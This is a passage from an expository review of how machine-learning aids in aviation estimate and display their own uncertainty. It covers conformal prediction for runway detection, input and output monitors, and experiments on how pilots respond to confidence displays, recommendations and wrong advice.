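This works because, if nothing distinguishes the new flight from the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. For 18 of those ranks, the score is no larger than the cut-off, and the range contains the true value.

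The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of errors, though a poor model gets wide ranges. But the 90% is an average over all flights. If nine flights in ten are in clear weather, the range could be right 94% of the time in clear weather and 54% of the time in storms, and the average would still be 90%. It is also an average over possible sets of calibration flights. With only 19 flights, about one set in twelve would produce a cut-off that covers less than 80% of future flights. More calibration flights reduce this risk. Stricter error rates also require more flights, and at an error rate of 0.1% the formula gives no usable cut-off with fewer than 999.

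The method assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probabilities. Calibrating the method on summer flights and applying it to a winter flight may break this assumption. Video may also break it, because consecutive frames from one approach resemble each other far more than frames from different approaches. A thousand frames from ten landings therefore contain much less information than a thousand separate landings.

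Zouzou and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the boxes that two detectors draw around a runway. In a landing system that uses these detectors, the next stage crops the image to the box and looks for the runway's corners, so a box that cuts off a corner can spoil the position estimate. The detectors scored 97% and 98% on average precision, the usual measure for detectors, which counts a box as correct if it overlaps the target enough. Their scores fell to about 1% when a box also had to contain the whole runway.

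The researchers calculated a separate cut-off for each side of the box and moved the sides outwards. They wanted the whole runway inside the box at least 70% of the time, so they divided the permitted 30% error equally among the four sides, allowing 7.5% each. This is cautious, because a bad box often misses on two sides. The enlarged boxes contained the runway in 74% to 77% of cases, with an average margin of 7 to 12 pixels per side, and the stricter score rose to between 53% and 57%. The method therefore works on these images, but a landing aid would need a much higher rate than 70%, which would require even larger boxes.

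Conformal prediction is also spreading to other parts of aviation. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) combines it with a prediction model and a nearest-neighbour classifier to monitor safety during test flights.

### From runway corners to the aircraft's position

If a system knows where a runway's four corners are on the earth and in the image, it can calculate where the camera is. Valentin and colleagues trained three networks to find the corners on LARD, a public collection of mostly synthetic runway images. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, and the networks ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The researchers had cropped each image around the runway, so the test did not include the harder step of finding the runway.

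Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, used more than a million real images from aircraft cameras, taken on day and night approaches to several airports, starting about 6 km from the runway. The team, most of them from Airbus, added a small network that predicts the error of each corner found by an existing detector. They left the detector itself unchanged, partly because changing its outputs could mean certifying it again. After they adjusted the predicted errors using separate images, the predicted regions contained the true corners about as often as they should.

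The calibration was worse for the aircraft's position, partly because the team converted pixel errors into metres with a linear approximation, which is inaccurate at long range. Suppose a runway 6,000 metres away appears 10 pixels wide, and the system estimates the distance from the width alone. It would calculate 6,667 metres if it measured 9 pixels and 5,455 metres if it measured 11. A linear approximation gives an error of 600 metres either way, which understates the error when the estimate is too far and overstates it when the estimate is too near. The calculation also treated the camera's lens data and mounting angle as exact, and finding the corners more accurately can't correct errors in those. The position estimate can therefore be poorly calibrated even when the corner estimates are well calibrated, and a pilot or an autopilot would use the position.

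### Confident errors outside the design domain

All these methods learn the size of the error from examples, so their estimates apply to conditions like those in the examples. Developers are supposed to record these conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that, under EASA's approach, the ODD lists the attributes and ranges for which the component should work, and developers check their training data against it. Training data can easily fall outside the ODD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared the 12,212 LARD training images with the landing approach they had defined and found that only 64% were inside it.

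A network still produces a confidence outside its operational design domain (ODD), but training has not tested that confidence. Many networks calculate confidence as 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is a sum of evidence from the image. A z of 2 gives a confidence of 88%. If an unusually bright image raises z to 6, the confidence rises to 99.8%, even though no training image was that bright. The formula gives a higher confidence for a higher z, whether or not z is still evidence of the same thing as in training.

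Klushyn and colleagues' detector failed in several frames recorded in fog at Charlotte airport, which differed from the training data, and its predicted errors did not consistently reflect the failures. This could mislead the software that combines the camera with other navigation sensors, because it weights each source by 1/σ². If the camera's predicted σ is 5 metres and the other sensors' combined σ is 10 metres, the camera gets 80% of the weight. A camera error of 100 metres would then shift the combined position by 80 metres.

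### Monitoring the inputs

An input monitor tries to reject such images before anyone relies on the output. Dario and colleagues tested two kinds of input monitor and a third monitor that examines the network itself:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a bank of at most 10 degrees.
- The distribution monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and number of edges in each image. It rejects the image if any value is at the extreme end of the range in the training data.
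- The model monitor records the network's internal values during correct detections and rejects outputs whose values fall outside the recorded ranges.

The runway detector made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. With all three monitors on, the system rejected just under half of these (9.7% of all images) and let the rest (10.5%) through. It also rejected another 31.1% of all images, on which the detector was correct.

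The monitors caught 48% of the detector's errors but rejected 40.8% of the images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The detector was still wrong on nearly 18% of the accepted images. The model monitor caught the most errors per rejected image. When it was used alone, the detector was wrong on 38% of the images it rejected. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

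They then added blur, fog, noise and other disturbances to the images. The table shows some results for the distribution monitor alone, as percentages of all images.

| Images | Detector wrong | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2 | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Light fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 31.1 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 1.2 | 66.6 |
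| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 32.7 | 13.4 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 |

The monitor caught every error in heavy noise by rejecting every image. In heavy fog it also rejected almost every image, although the detector was right about 70% of the time. It missed most of the errors in medium frosted blur, probably because this blur hides the runway's outline without changing the four measured properties much. The model monitor could not replace it in bad conditions. In heavy noise, the model monitor let through about 94% of the images that the detector got wrong, perhaps because the noise disturbs the internal values that this monitor relies on.

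The ODD monitor could not help with any of these disturbances. The ODD requires clear daylight, but the image data included no weather information, so the monitor checked only the geometry. An aircraft might get weather information from another source, but the monitor would then depend on how current that information was. EASA counts uncertainty from machine learning among the main challenges for its guidance, which also covers monitoring.

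Valentin and colleagues instead check the output with a method adapted from RAIM. The system calculates the aircraft's position from the four corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from that position. If the differences are large compared with the stated errors, the corners cannot all be right. In one image the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible camera position fitted all four corners, so the check rejected the result. When the researchers introduced the same error into all their validation images, the check clearly distinguished the faulty cases from the normal ones.

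The check doesn't need a list of permitted weather or a measure of how unusual an image is. But it depends on the stated errors being about right, and it gets weaker when the corners are wrong in the same way. If all four shift together, they can still fit a runway seen from a slightly different place, so the system accepts a false position. A GPS receiver can make the same mistake when a spoofer keeps the counterfeit signals consistent with each other.

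## How uncertainty is shown and what pilots do with it

Once a machine has estimated its own error, the designer has to decide how to show it. A simple caution such as UNABLE RNP is enough for position error, because a rule sets the limit. No rule sets how much uncertainty is acceptable when a program suggests an unfamiliar airport, because that depends on the fuel, the passengers and the alternatives. The pilot therefore needs to see the uncertainty and weigh it.

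### Forms of display

A number is the most exact way to show uncertainty. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* (2020) presents a tool that prints a percentage beside each possible route past a thunderstorm. In one example, path A has an 89% chance of coming too close to the storm in the next 45 minutes, compared with 29% for path B.

Graded words and alerts are quicker to read. An alarm can, for example, add "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high". But people may not know what a grade means. Rockwell Collins built a weather radar that marked some storm cells as "possibly hazardous", which left the pilot to guess how likely that was. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) avoided this problem by teaching participants that "somewhat confident" meant 60% and "highly confident" meant 90%.

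A trend line plots the machine's confidence over time, so it shows rises and falls that a single number would not. If confidence has fallen from 95% to 60% in the past minute, something has probably changed, and the pilot can look for the cause.

Shaded regions on a map show where a storm may be. To make such a map, forecasters run several weather models, or one model several times with slightly different inputs, and count how many runs predict heavy rain at each point. If three runs out of five do, the map shows 60% there. The shaded area includes every place where any run predicts the storm, so it is usually larger than the storm in any single run. Knecht (2019) notes in *Exploring General Aviation Pilots' Response to Graphical Presentation of Probabilistic Weather* that pilots may steer further from the storm for this reason alone.

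Showing the age of the data helps pilots use weather radar pictures sent to the cockpit by data link. In the United States, these pictures come from NEXRAD, a network of ground radars. *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)* (Parmar, 2020) reports that they can be 14 minutes old and that pilots typically treat them as live. In 14 minutes, a storm moving at 30 knots travels 7 nautical miles and an aircraft at 140 knots travels 33. A time stamp lets the pilot allow for this movement if it gives the time of the radar scan, not the time the picture arrived.

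### When a suggestion is worth following

Suppose that following a suggestion gains B if it is right and costs C if it is wrong, both compared with rejecting it. If p is the probability that it is right, the average gain from following it is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

In this invented example, a passenger needs a hospital and the machine suggests a nearby airport. If the runway is open, as the machine assumes, the passenger gets to a hospital 15 minutes sooner than with the crew's choice. If it is closed, the crew has to fly on and the passenger arrives 30 minutes later than with the crew's choice. The threshold for following the suggestion is a confidence of 30 / (15 + 30), or 67%. At 80% confidence, following it saves 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average. At 60%, it loses 3 minutes on average.

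The threshold changes with the stakes. If the aircraft is short of fuel, the crew might consider a wasted approach as bad as a delay of 285 minutes, which would raise the threshold to 95%. The machine usually has no information about the stakes, which is a reason to show the crew its confidence instead of hiding every suggestion below a fixed level.

An overall reliability figure cannot settle a single case. Suppose the machine in this example is right 80% of the time, but much less often when its runway data is old:

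| Suggestions | Share of all suggestions | Right | Average result of following |
|---|---|---|---|
| From fresh data | 75% | 95% | 12.75 minutes saved |
| From old data | 25% | 35% | 14.25 minutes lost |
| All | 100% | 80% | 6 minutes saved |

A crew that knows only the 80% figure should follow every suggestion, because 80% is above the 67% threshold. Doing so saves 6 minutes on average. A crew that can see the confidence in each case follows the suggestions based on fresh data, rejects the others and saves 9.6 minutes on average.

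The extra information only helps if it moves some suggestions across the threshold. If a wrong suggestion lost the crew 5 minutes instead of 30, the threshold would be 25%, and the crew should follow even the suggestions from old data. The stated confidence also has to be calibrated. The invented runway detector in the previous section was right only 84% of the time when its confidence was 95%. With a threshold of 90%, a pilot who believed the detector would follow all these outputs and be worse off on average.

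### Confidence in an icing aid

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots make better decisions when they can see a machine's confidence in each case. The machine was a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Ice can make an aircraft stall, and the right response depends on where it has formed. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator. One group knew only the machine's overall reliability, while the other saw a continually updated graph of its confidence.

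The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls from icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The graph may have prevented stalls by encouraging these reversals, since a pilot who knows that the aid's advice is uncertain has a reason to keep watching how the aircraft responds and to try something else if things get worse.

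This is the strongest evidence for showing confidence to pilots, because the participants were experienced, the task was realistic and stalls are an objective measure. But according to Tatasciore and colleagues, many of the pilots reported that they rejected every low-confidence suggestion even though some were correct, which is underreliance. If there are only two possible responses and the stakes are equal, a suggestion with 60% confidence is still the better choice, because the alternative is right only 40% of the time.

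Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit from confidence labels in an experiment that used 131 university students instead of pilots. The students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with an aid whose suggestions were right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw each suggestion labelled as highly or somewhat confident. The highly confident suggestions were right 90% of the time, and the somewhat confident ones 60% of the time.

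The students responded to the labels. When the aid was highly confident, they accepted 91% of its correct suggestions and rejected 64% of its wrong ones. When it was only somewhat confident, they accepted 87% and rejected 74%. Lower confidence therefore went with fewer wrong suggestions accepted but more correct ones rejected, and the group with labels was no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones than the group without.

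These rates imply that the students chose correctly in about 88% of the highly confident cases, slightly less than the 90% they would have got by accepting every suggestion. In the somewhat confident cases they chose correctly about 82% of the time, far above the aid's 60%, because they could check its work. The choice was between two options with equal stakes, and suggestions with either label were right more than half the time, so a label alone never justified rejecting a suggestion and could only help the students decide which ones were most worth checking.

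Showing the aid's calculations helped more. The students then accepted 91% of the correct suggestions instead of 86% and decided faster, but they were no better at rejecting wrong ones. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite two studies by Bartlett and McCarley, who found no benefit from showing an aid's certainty as a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage.

Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, found that stated confidence can also lead people to report targets that are not there. Their 41 students looked at each radar image for one second and then said whether it contained a target. In poor images without a target, the students reported one 81% of the time when the aid gave its confidence as 75%, compared with 57% without an aid. Spain and Bliss liken this to automation bias.

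Although the false alarm rate rose with the aid, the number of false alarms fell. Without the aid, 12 of 24 images had no target, and the students reported a target in roughly 7 of those. The aid was calibrated, so only 6 of the 24 images with 75% confidence had no target, and the students reported a target in about 5 of those. It is reasonable to say "target" more readily when a target is more likely, but this makes it harder for the person to catch the machine's mistakes.

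### When two displays disagree

Pilots can face uncertainty even if no display indicates it, because two displays may show different things. An airliner's own radar shows the current weather along the flight path, but often not the full extent of a storm. Datalinked radar shows the whole storm, but with a delay. Bliss, Fallon and colleagues (2005), in *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather*, studied how 12 airline crews, each a captain and a first officer, made decisions when faced with such conflicts on simulated flights between New York and Miami.

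Each crew met six weather events and decided at 160, 80, 40 and 20 nautical miles whether to turn away. In some cases both displays showed the storm, and in others only one did. The crews wanted to turn away in 189 of the 288 decisions. Only 171 decisions, or 59%, matched the answers of two airline captains who reviewed the flights.

The crews' confidence was a poor guide to how well they decided, and it was lowest in the situation where they decided best. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their confidence in the decision at 93 when both displays showed the storm, 90 when only the on-board radar did, and 87 when only the datalinked radar did. Compared with when both displays showed the storm, the odds of a correct decision were about four times as high when only the datalinked radar showed it and half as high when only the on-board radar did.

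This may be partly because the crews trusted the on-board radar more. When the radar showed nothing, they were much less likely to want to turn, which may often have been right. The result depends heavily on the two captains' judgement, though. The four decisions about each storm were also not independent, because a crew that chose wrongly at 160 miles tended to stick with its choice.

Pilots also report more trust in equipment that is part of the aircraft. *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* presents an online survey of 108 airline, corporate and general aviation pilots. The most common information conflicts were about weather, typically between a certified display in the instrument panel and an uncertified application on an electronic flight bag. Most pilots trusted the certified display. They cited its accuracy, reliability and more recent data,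 and said they knew more about the source.

Most also acted on the certified display. Their reasons included trust, training, the requirement to use it, and the fact that it showed the more dangerous situation. The threshold formula supports the last reason. If a needless detour is 5 units worse than staying on course, and flying into a storm is 95 units worse than taking the same detour to avoid it, turning away is worthwhile whenever the chance of a storm is above 5%, so a crew can sensibly act on a warning that is probably false.

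A source's reputation can also change how people read its confidence. In Spain and Bliss's experiment, some students heard that their aid was an advanced expert system, and others heard that it was obsolete. With poor images and a stated confidence of 75%, the first group reported a target in 20.3 of 24 cases and the second in 17.8. Pilots might give too little weight to the confidence of a diversion assistant on a tablet because the assistant is not part of the certified panel, even if it has better data.

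### Storm forecasts and the risk of a whole route

Knecht tested probabilistic storm maps on 18 general aviation pilots, who fly outside the scheduled airlines. They had a median of 290 flight hours. Each pilot steered around simulated storms on a laptop in nine scenarios, trying to stay at least 20 nautical miles from heavy weather. One display showed only past radar images. The other two added a forecast for the next 30 minutes, one from a single model run and the other as probabilities from many runs.

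The pilots preferred both forecast displays to the past images. When they rated how safe each display could keep them, on a scale from 1 to 7, the past images scored 2.8, the single forecast 4.8 and the probabilities 5.7. The difference between the two forecasts was not statistically significant. These ratings do not show that the pilots flew more safely, and the study's sponsors told Knecht not to measure how close the pilots came to the storms.

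The pilots said they would accept an average 22% chance of meeting heavy weather on a probabilistic display, though their answers varied widely. Accepting that level is a problem because a distant storm can look safer than it is. Forecasts get less certain further ahead, so the map spreads the same total probability over a larger area. If the error in a small storm's position doubles in both directions, the area is four times as large and the probability at each point falls to about a quarter. A storm that would show as 80% at short range might show as 20% at long range. A pilot who accepts 22% could head straight for it and see the displayed risk rise on the way.

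A map also leaves the pilot to add up the risk along a route. If the chance of meeting a storm in one stretch of the flight is p, and the stretches are independent, the chance of meeting at least one in n stretches is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A pilot cannot work out the total risk along a route from the map, because it depends on how the risks in each stretch are related. With a 5% chance in each five-minute stretch, the risk over 45 minutes is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, if the stretches are independent. But storms do not move independently of each other, and if the same storm threatens every stretch, the total may be much closer to 5%.

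The RSAT tool gives this total directly, as the chance of coming within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. The researchers tested it on 324 students, not pilots, who judged whether routes were safe and how sure they were. One group saw only radar images, while the other three also saw percentages, with a different level of accuracy for each group.

The study measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The most accurate version of the tool scored 0.04, the score you would get by giving 80% to every dangerous route and 20% to every safe one. The least accurate version scored 0.17, which the researchers took as typical of existing forecasts.

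With radar images alone, the students' confidence in their own decisions scored about 0.25, no better than chance (lower scores are better). *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* reports that the most accurate version of the tool improved this score by 41%, and the version typical of existing forecasts by only 7%, which works out to scores of about 0.15 and 0.23. The tool's own percentages scored 0.04 and 0.17, so the students would have been better calibrated if they had simply relied on them. The percentages can help, but most of the benefit depends on better forecasts than the researchers considered available.

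### Advice after an avionics failure

Some modern aircraft run many functions on a shared network of computers. If a fault leaves too little capacity for all of them, someone has to choose which to switch off. Montano, McDermid and Cairns, in *Effective Naturalistic Decision Support for Dynamic Reconfiguration Onboard Modern Aircraft*, tested an aid for this decision on 13 pilots qualified on the Boeing 737. In the first experiment the aid gave two suggestions, one of them wrong. Each pilot made two decisions with each of three kinds of information:

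| Information shown | Right decisions out of 26 | Average time | Workload, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the fault | 15 | 37 s | 52 |
| Description and diagram | 20 | 35 s | 47 |
| Description, diagram, explanation, consequences and reliability | 22 | 29 s | 39 |

The pilots did little better than guessing when they had only the description. The fullest display had the best results on every measure, but some of the improvement may come from practice, because all the pilots used the three displays in the same order, ending with the fullest. We can also learn little about uncertainty from the experiment, because the aid always gave its reliability as "full".

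The second experiment varied the stated reliability of the suggestions. Each pilot first got a correct suggestion marked as fully reliable, then a wrong one marked as low reliability for one group and medium for the other. The medium group took an average of 42 seconds over both tests, compared with 33 for the low group, and reported a higher workload. Montano and colleagues conclude that a low rating helps pilots reject bad advice, but say the experiment was too small for firm conclusions about accuracy.

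Pilots also never saw a wrong suggestion without a reliability rating, so there is no direct comparison between showing the rating and hiding it. They never saw a correct suggestion with a low rating either, so the experiment could not detect the underreliance that the pilots in the icing study reported.

### Objections to showing uncertainty

Reading an uncertainty display takes time and attention. In Knecht's test, pilots spent about 82 seconds on each scenario with either forecast display, compared with 61 seconds with past images, partly because the forecast animation was longer. The pilots' ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly. Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall increase in workload from confidence labels, and the airline crews studied by Bliss and colleagues did not report a higher workload when their displays disagreed.

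Pilots seem to do most of the extra work in doubtful cases, such as the medium ratings in the avionics experiment. This time is well spent if the pilot can check the suggestion. If not, thinking for a long time about a suggestion close to the threshold gains little, because following and rejecting it have nearly the same expected result.

Pilots can also misread probabilities. One of Knecht's pilots found it easy to confuse the probability colours with the strength of the rain, and another mixed up the single forecast and the probabilistic one. Few could explain in detail how the two forecasts differed. The avionics aid's screen showed "Uncertainty: 79%", which could mean 79% sure or 79% unsure.

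Better wording and training may prevent some of these errors. The RSAT paper cites Joslyn and Nichols, who found that people understood wind forecasts better as "90% chance" than as "9 out of 10". It also cites Doyle, who found that people understand cumulative risk better when it is given as the chance that something happens at least once, rather than the chance that it never happens. The RSAT students' confidence became better calibrated after training with feedback. But the paper notes that pilots in a study by Matthews and DeLaura, whose display gave the probabilities, still flew into areas that other pilots would probably avoid.

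A precise number can make an estimate look more exact than it is. If engineers check 100 outputs given 80% confidence and find 80 right, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 72% to 88%, so showing 79% instead of 80% would be pointless. Sharp pictures may have a similar effect. Parmar cites an experiment by Beringer and Ball in which pilots with high-resolution radar images were more likely to continue into bad weather, believing that they could fly around or between the storm cells. Rounded numbers or broad grades avoid some of this false precision, but a grade that covers 50% to 80% is little help if the threshold is 67%.

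Poor calibration is a more serious objection, because a better display cannot correct it. The students in the weather and vehicle experiments got feedback that could help them learn how far to trust the aid. Airline pilots rarely get such feedback on diversions, since they seldom divert and usually don't find out how a landing at the rejected airport would have gone. Engineers therefore have to check calibration before the system goes into service, with separate checks for difficult conditions such as fog.

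Asking users how much they trust a system is not enough to tell how much they rely on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. None was in aviation, and none formally analysed calibration. In the one study that deliberately introduced AI errors, people's reliance on the AI fell less than their stated trust.

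A calibrated display helps only if people act on it. In a simulated road inspection by drone in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, a reliability indicator dropped sharply when the weather turned bad. Participants who had only this indicator kept relying on the automatic inspection, although they could have done better by hand. Those who also got a prompt when they seemed to be trusting the automation too much were better at telling good road from potholes in the bad weather.

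## How the form of the help changes what pilots decide

An aircraft's ice-detection system can show the pilot where the ice is or what to do about it. Both displays use the same data and leave the decision to the pilot, but they can lead to different decisions, especially when the data is wrong. Researchers study this by giving pilots different versions of an aid and making some of its output wrong on purpose.

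### Status and command displays in icing

Ice can stall the wing or the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back of most aircraft. The two stalls need nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who confuses them makes the stall worse. The pilot lowers the nose and adds power to recover from a wing stall, but pulls the nose up and retracts the flaps to recover from a tailplane stall.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two kinds of help with in-flight icing on 27 commercial pilots, in three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where ice had formed, and one had a command display that showed how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a motion-base simulator that reproduced the shaking that ice causes. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight on the tailplane, and four had none. The aid was right 70% of the time.

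Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), a team that included Sarter, report that the pilots' stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with an aid that gave correct information, and 89% with an aid that gave wrong information. The two rates with an aid combine results from both displays.

The threshold formula for following a suggestion also applies to an aid as a whole. Correct information lowered the stall rate by 12 percentage points, and wrong information raised it by 59. The aid therefore has to be right more than 59 / (12 + 59), or 83%, of the time to prevent more stalls than it causes. If it were right 70% of the time, the average stall rate would be 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89, or about 39%, compared with 30% without the aid. This assumes that the published rates apply to all the approaches with ice.

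Pilots may have missed the aid's mistakes because they have few ways to check for ice themselves. In a survey by the same project, 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detect ice mainly by sight. But they cannot always see the tailplane, and at night they may see little of the wing.

Wrong information did the most harm on the command display and in unfamiliar types of icing. A pilot with a status display still has to work out the response, so may notice that the aircraft is not behaving as the display indicates. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

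Bragg and colleagues make an exception for emergencies that need an immediate response, such as a stall, where they would accept a command display even though it will sometimes be wrong. They prefer a status display when the pilot has more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. This advice is hard to apply to icing, because a stall is urgent and the wrong recovery can be fatal.

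### A suggested route or a map of safe routes

The helicopter planner by Friesen and colleagues allows a similar comparison because its advisory and constraint-based displays use the same computation. Eight helicopter pilots, with experience ranging from about 100 hours to several thousand, flew with both displays and with a baseline display that showed only the helicopter, the targets, the bad weather and the direct distances.

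Each pilot flew two courses with each display. On one course, the best route went through a gap between two weather areas, which neither aid could find. On the other, the planner did not account for a new weather area that the map showed. The table shows how many of the eight pilots chose the best way around the weather.

| Situation | Baseline | Suggested route | Constraint-based |
|---|---|---|---|
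| Best route goes through a gap | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| New weather missing from the calculation | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Total out of 16 | 14 | 6 | 14 |

All eight pilots found the gap with the baseline display. The advisory display showed everything the baseline display did, so the pilots who flew the long way around with it also had the gap on their screens.

No pilot followed the suggested route into the new weather area. Four pilots kept to the suggested side and added a detour, even though the other side was now shorter. Friesen and colleagues think the pilots used the wrong suggestion as a starting point for their own plans. The difference between the displays was statistically significant for the gap, but not for the new weather once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests.

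The longer way around also uses more fuel. Before each leg, the pilots predicted whether they had enough fuel to reach the next target. When new weather appeared, three of seven pilots with the suggested route predicted they had enough and then ran out. All three had taken the longer way. One pilot did so with the constraint-based display, and none did with the baseline. The researchers excluded the eighth pilot's predictions because of problems handling the simulated helicopter.

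Even so, the pilots liked the advisory display best. They still rated it highly when new weather appeared, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the constraint-based display in that situation. Most pilots did not realise they had made worse decisions, so their ratings were unlikely to reflect this. Their ratings of workload and of their own situation awareness also did not differ significantly between displays. An airline that chose equipment based on pilots' preferences could therefore pick the display that leads to the worst decisions.

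The constraint-based display avoided the harm, but the pilots did no better with it than with the plain map. They found it hard to learn, and one complained that "you must calculate and do too much". They had little time to practise, and a helicopter pilot has to keep both hands on the controls. More training or a simpler design might make the display more helpful.

### Replanning an airline flight

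In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) found a similar problem in airline flight planning. They call a decision aid brittle if it may fail in situations its designers did not foresee. The usual safeguard is to keep a person in the loop who can apply their own expertise.

They tested this safeguard with 30 airline pilots, who had to change a route during the flight. The experiment used three versions of a planning program. In the first, pilots sketched their own routes and the program showed the consequences. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the route that used the least fuel. The third added a suggestion that appeared unprompted.

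*An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning* reports that one of the designs in the experiment led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change to the flight plan. Pilots had the final say in every version, so having the authority to reject bad advice does not ensure that people will reject it. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as consistent with their finding that recommendations increase overreliance.

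### Four versions of a diversion assistant

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether pilots would be better at judging a machine's advice if its help began before the emergency. They built four versions of their diversion assistant, all with a map and a table that lists the runway, weather, flying time and fuel left on arrival for each nearby airport.

| Version | In normal flight | In an emergency |
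|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not available | Map and table only |
| Recommendations | Not available | Up to three recommended airports, with problems in yellow or red |
| Continuous support | Map and table, with problems in yellow or red | Colours adjusted to the type of emergency, no recommended airport |
| Combined | Same as continuous support | Same as recommendations |

Continuous support runs during normal flight and marks the limitations of the available options. It is meant to encourage forward reasoning, in which the pilot works from the facts to a decision, as FOR-DEC requires. A recommended airport encourages backward reasoning, in which the pilot starts with the answer and looks for reasons to accept or reject it.

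The 32 participants came from four German airlines, and eight used each version. All but two were first officers, and the median experience was 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot sat alone at an Airbus A320 simulator with the assistant on a tablet, thought aloud and announced which airport to divert to, but did not have to fly there. Everyone did the same three scenarios in the same order.

The first scenario was an engine failure after take-off from Geneva on a flight to London. The assistant recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a large airport with good facilities. The researchers meant this to be a good suggestion that would build trust, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it.

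The second scenario was the heart attack on the flight from Tenerife. The assistant suggested Casablanca, but the four reviewing pilots had preferred Faro or Tenerife. In the experiment, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Seven of the eight baseline pilots also chose Casablanca, so the result is not evidence of overreliance.

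### The Hanover trap

The third scenario was the power cut at Hamburg, where the assistant recommended Hanover because it had no data on the other diverting flights. The researchers made Hanover look better by giving the airports along the route, such as Berlin, slightly worse weather. They told the pilots beforehand that the assistant considered only what was in the table.

Pilots who said they would ask air traffic control about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of space. Those who asked what their company preferred learned that it would accept Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. The pilots who still chose Hanover were therefore the ones who had not considered traffic.

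| Version | Chose Hanover | Rejected Hanover because of traffic | Chose another airport for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuous support | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Combined | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The relative risk is the share of pilots who chose Hanover with one version, divided by the share in the baseline group. For recommendations, it is (6/8) / (1/8) = 6. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39, so the true effect could be anywhere from none to very large. The interval is wide mainly because only one baseline pilot chose Hanover. If two had, the relative risk would have been 3.

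Zhang and colleagues also calculated a 2% probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the expected direction, which is below the usual limit of 5%. With one more Hanover choice in the baseline group, the probability would have been about 7%.

The relative risk was 4 for continuous support and 3 for the combined version. Neither group differed significantly from the baseline or from the recommendations group. The same calculation for 6 against 3 pilots gives about 16%. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that recommendations alone led pilots into the trap, but much weaker evidence that continuous support protects them.

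The pilots' reasons make the comparison less clear. Five of the eight baseline pilots rejected Hanover because of traffic, as did five of the eight in the combined group. Two other baseline pilots avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer, without discussing traffic. The baseline group's lead over the combined group therefore came from pilots who avoided the trap without noticing it. Only two pilots in the recommendations group thought of traffic, but with groups of eight, the difference between five and two could easily be chance.

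Both of these pilots had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options, which only three pilots in that group did. This fits the idea that forward reasoning helps pilots think of things the machine leaves out, although pilots who think independently might have remembered the traffic anyway.

### How a red highlight becomes a suggestion

Half of the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover, although their version did not recommend any airport. The colours may have influenced them. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, with braking action of "medium to good", and the assistant showed this in red. Pilots in the baseline group, who saw the same words without the colour, either said the wet runway was not a problem or did not mention it.

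Many pilots who saw the red highlight also considered the runway acceptable but found the colour hard to ignore. One said the highlight made Hanover more attractive because, with red, "it doesn't look so good". Three of the eight pilots with continuous support looked for airports without highlights.

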